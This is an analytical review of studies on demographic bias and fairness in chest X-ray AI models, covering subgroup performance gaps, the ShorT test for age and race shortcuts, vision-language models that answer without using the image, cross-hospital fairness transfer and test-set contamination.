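In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a model with radiologists in the same way. The model, CheXzero, learned by matching X-rays with reports. On 666 CheXpert test images, it was about as accurate as three radiologists at recognising three conditions, but the difference in missed disease between groups was larger for the model than for the radiologists.

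This is better evidence than a gap on its own, because the model and the radiologists were tested on the same patients. But the sample is small. If Black patients make up about 5% of these images, as they do in CheXpert as a whole, there are about 36 images of them, and only some of those show any one condition. The study reports p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are impossible to justify with so few patients. They probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent data.

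*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting one foundation model, Rad-DINO, on a rebalanced MIMIC-CXR test set. The simplest adds only a linear classifier to the model's final features, while the most elaborate combines features from four of its layers. The most elaborate method had the highest AUROC for all eight labels, with increases from 0.812 to 0.840 for "No Finding" and from 0.886 to 0.940 for pneumothorax. But it didn't consistently reduce the gaps between groups. For example, the race gap shrank for lung lesions, while the gap between X-ray views grew for atelectasis.

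The rebalancing gave the groups equal numbers of images and the same disease rates. This controls for less than it seems to, because AUROC hardly depends on how common a disease is. Differences in disease severity between the groups would still affect AUROC.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) controlled the mix of diseases more strictly. It tested five vision-language models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14. For each combination of two sexes, three age bands and seven findings, it used 72 images with the finding and 72 without it. It found no significant differences by sex or age after correcting for 16 comparisons. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five points.

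The result is informative mainly for the two best models, MedGemma and Lingshu, which answered 70% and 62% of the questions correctly. The other three scored between 50% and 53%. A model that always answers "no" gets exactly half of these questions right in every group, so comparing its overall accuracy across groups would show no gap. ChestX-ray14 also has no race labels.

Group size poorly predicts which patients a model performs worst on. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report in *FairLLaVA* that several models that write radiology reports do worse on MIMIC-CXR for White patients, the largest group. These patients may have more complicated X-rays, and comparing whole reports doesn't control for that.

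Their combined measure of quality and fairness divides the average score by one plus the gap between the best and worst groups, so the result depends on the units. Suppose model A has an average score of 60% with a gap of 5 points, and model B has an average of 50% with a gap of 1 point. Model A ranks higher if these are written as fractions (0.57 against 0.50), but model B ranks higher if they are written as percentages (25 against 10).

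### Testing whether a model uses age

Even a gap between otherwise similar patients doesn't show that the model uses their age, sex or race as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues designed a test for this, called ShorT, which changes how much the model knows about the attribute:

1. Train a network to recognise a disease and, at the same time, to predict the patient's age from the same features.
2. Vary how strongly the age task affects those features. A positive setting makes the network learn more about age, and a negative one makes it discard that information.
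3. Measure how well a new classifier can predict age from the finished features, and how much the network's error rates vary with age.
4. Repeat this for 25 settings with five networks each, and check whether the networks that know more about age are also less fair.

The researchers tried the test on fluid around the lungs in ChestX-ray14, where patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without it. They also removed some training images to widen or eliminate the age difference. Two further experiments covered race and enlarged hearts in CheXpert, and age and acne in skin photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more information about the attribute were less fair.

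| Condition | Attribute | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, stronger link with age | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced by age | Age | About 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | – | 0.47 | under 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The correlation rose and fell with the link between age and disease, as it should if the test detects shortcuts. In diagnosing enlarged hearts, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so using race had not helped.

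Brown and colleagues conclude that the network used a shortcut for fluid in the original data but not for acne. That distinction is weak, because the two correlations, 0.22 and 0.18, are close. Even a small correlation would also become statistically significant if the researchers trained enough networks. The results for enlarged hearts and for the strengthened link with age are much clearer.

The acne result still shows that worst-group accuracy can't replace such a test, because a low score for older patients would look the same whether or not age was a shortcut. The network was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, with differences of up to 53% per decade of age, but reducing the age information it encoded didn't reliably shrink those differences.

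Measuring how much information about age a network encodes isn't enough to assess fairness either. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the stronger link. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that features from Rad-DINO's early layers carried the least information about race, but classifiers built on them had the largest gaps between groups.

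Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a much closer relationship. Across networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, how well age could be predicted from the features correlated at 0.82 with the age gap in underdiagnosis for "No Finding". Because age helps to predict this label, the correlation is good evidence that networks use age, but weaker evidence that using it is a mistake.

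### Correct answers without the right X-ray

Some vision-language models can answer correctly without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images. One system that received only the text of each question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that received the X-ray. On a subset where the correct answer was always "yes", it scored 91.8%.

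To test whether the other systems used the image, the researchers replaced it with another patient's X-ray and kept the question the same. If the new patient also has the disease in question, the correct answer stays the same; otherwise, it reverses. The table shows how many of a system's originally correct answers changed after each replacement.

| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
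|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the image | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, so the results give little evidence that it detected disease in the images.

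When the correct answer was reversed, the top four systems kept their original answer roughly half of the time. Ordinary mistakes on the new X-ray can produce the same result as ignoring it. The first system in the table receives only the image, with no question text, yet it also kept 40% of its answers. The top four changed their answers about two to three times as often when the correct answer was reversed as when it stayed the same, which is a clearer sign that they use the image. The researchers sorted the systems into the same categories when they repeated the test on CheXpert.

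A system can get a high worst-group accuracy (WGA) by guessing from the name of the disease without using the X-ray, although one that always answers "yes" would score zero because it would get every negative case wrong. Suppose that half of the questions are about a disease present in 80% of patients, and half are about one present in 20%. A system that always answers "yes" for the common disease and "no" for the rarer one is right on 80% of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones. If the disease rates are the same for men and women, its WGA over the four groups is also 80%.

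Combining results for different diseases can also hide a dangerous failure. In Kale and Bajwa's tests, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), while Lingshu found 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL also missed all 432 cases in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung.

A benchmark based on predicting "No Finding" could easily fail to reveal that a model misses pneumothorax. Pneumothorax appears in 8.7% of CheXpert images and 3.4% of MIMIC-CXR images. If a model labeled all of these images "No Finding", its accuracy on abnormal images would fall by at most ten points on CheXpert and six on MIMIC-CXR. The loss could be spread evenly across all races and both sexes, in which case the model would appear fair despite missing a condition that can kill within hours.

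### Fairness at other hospitals

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes, six training methods and many settings. For each attribute, they compared how often the networks missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those 80 or over.

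On MIMIC-CXR itself, models trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and a method that removes information about age from the features could close this gap with little change in AUROC.

For "No Finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in how reliable their probabilities were. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age. This trade-off is expected when disease rates differ between groups, so a hospital has to decide which kind of equality it needs.

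The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently. When the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of race and sex, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

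Half of those combinations involve race, and CheXpert is the only outside collection in the study with race labels. The race results therefore show whether fairness carried over from Boston to Stanford, but not whether it would carry over to hospitals in general.

Networks whose features contained less information about the attribute were often the fairest at other hospitals. That could help a developer choose between models before seeing data from a new hospital. The new hospital would still need to measure error rates in its own patients, because the evidence on whether such information causes unfairness is mixed.

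### Models that have already seen the test images

Foundation models pose another problem for benchmarks built from public data, because they may have trained on the test images. A vision-language model may also have trained on the radiologists' reports that the test labels come from. CheXzero, for example, was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its results on that dataset are weaker evidence about new patients than its results on CheXpert.

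Setting aside test images before training prevents overlap between training and test data only if everyone sets aside the same images. Bhosale and colleagues use a version of MIMIC-CXR with about 2,500 test images and train on nearly all the rest. SubpopBench makes its own random split, so Bhosale and colleagues' training set would include most of SubpopBench's test images, and probably other X-rays of the same patients.

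Memorising the images could raise every group's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. If a model memorises unusual examples more readily than common ones, it could gain most in the smallest groups, and its worst-group accuracy would rise without any benefit to new patients from those groups. None of these studies measures this effect.

A poor result is still useful, since having seen the test images should make a model better at them. If a model does badly for one group even on familiar images, it probably won't do better for new patients from that group. A good result is much harder to interpret, so a developer who wants to claim that a foundation model is fair needs to test it on X-rays that have never been public.
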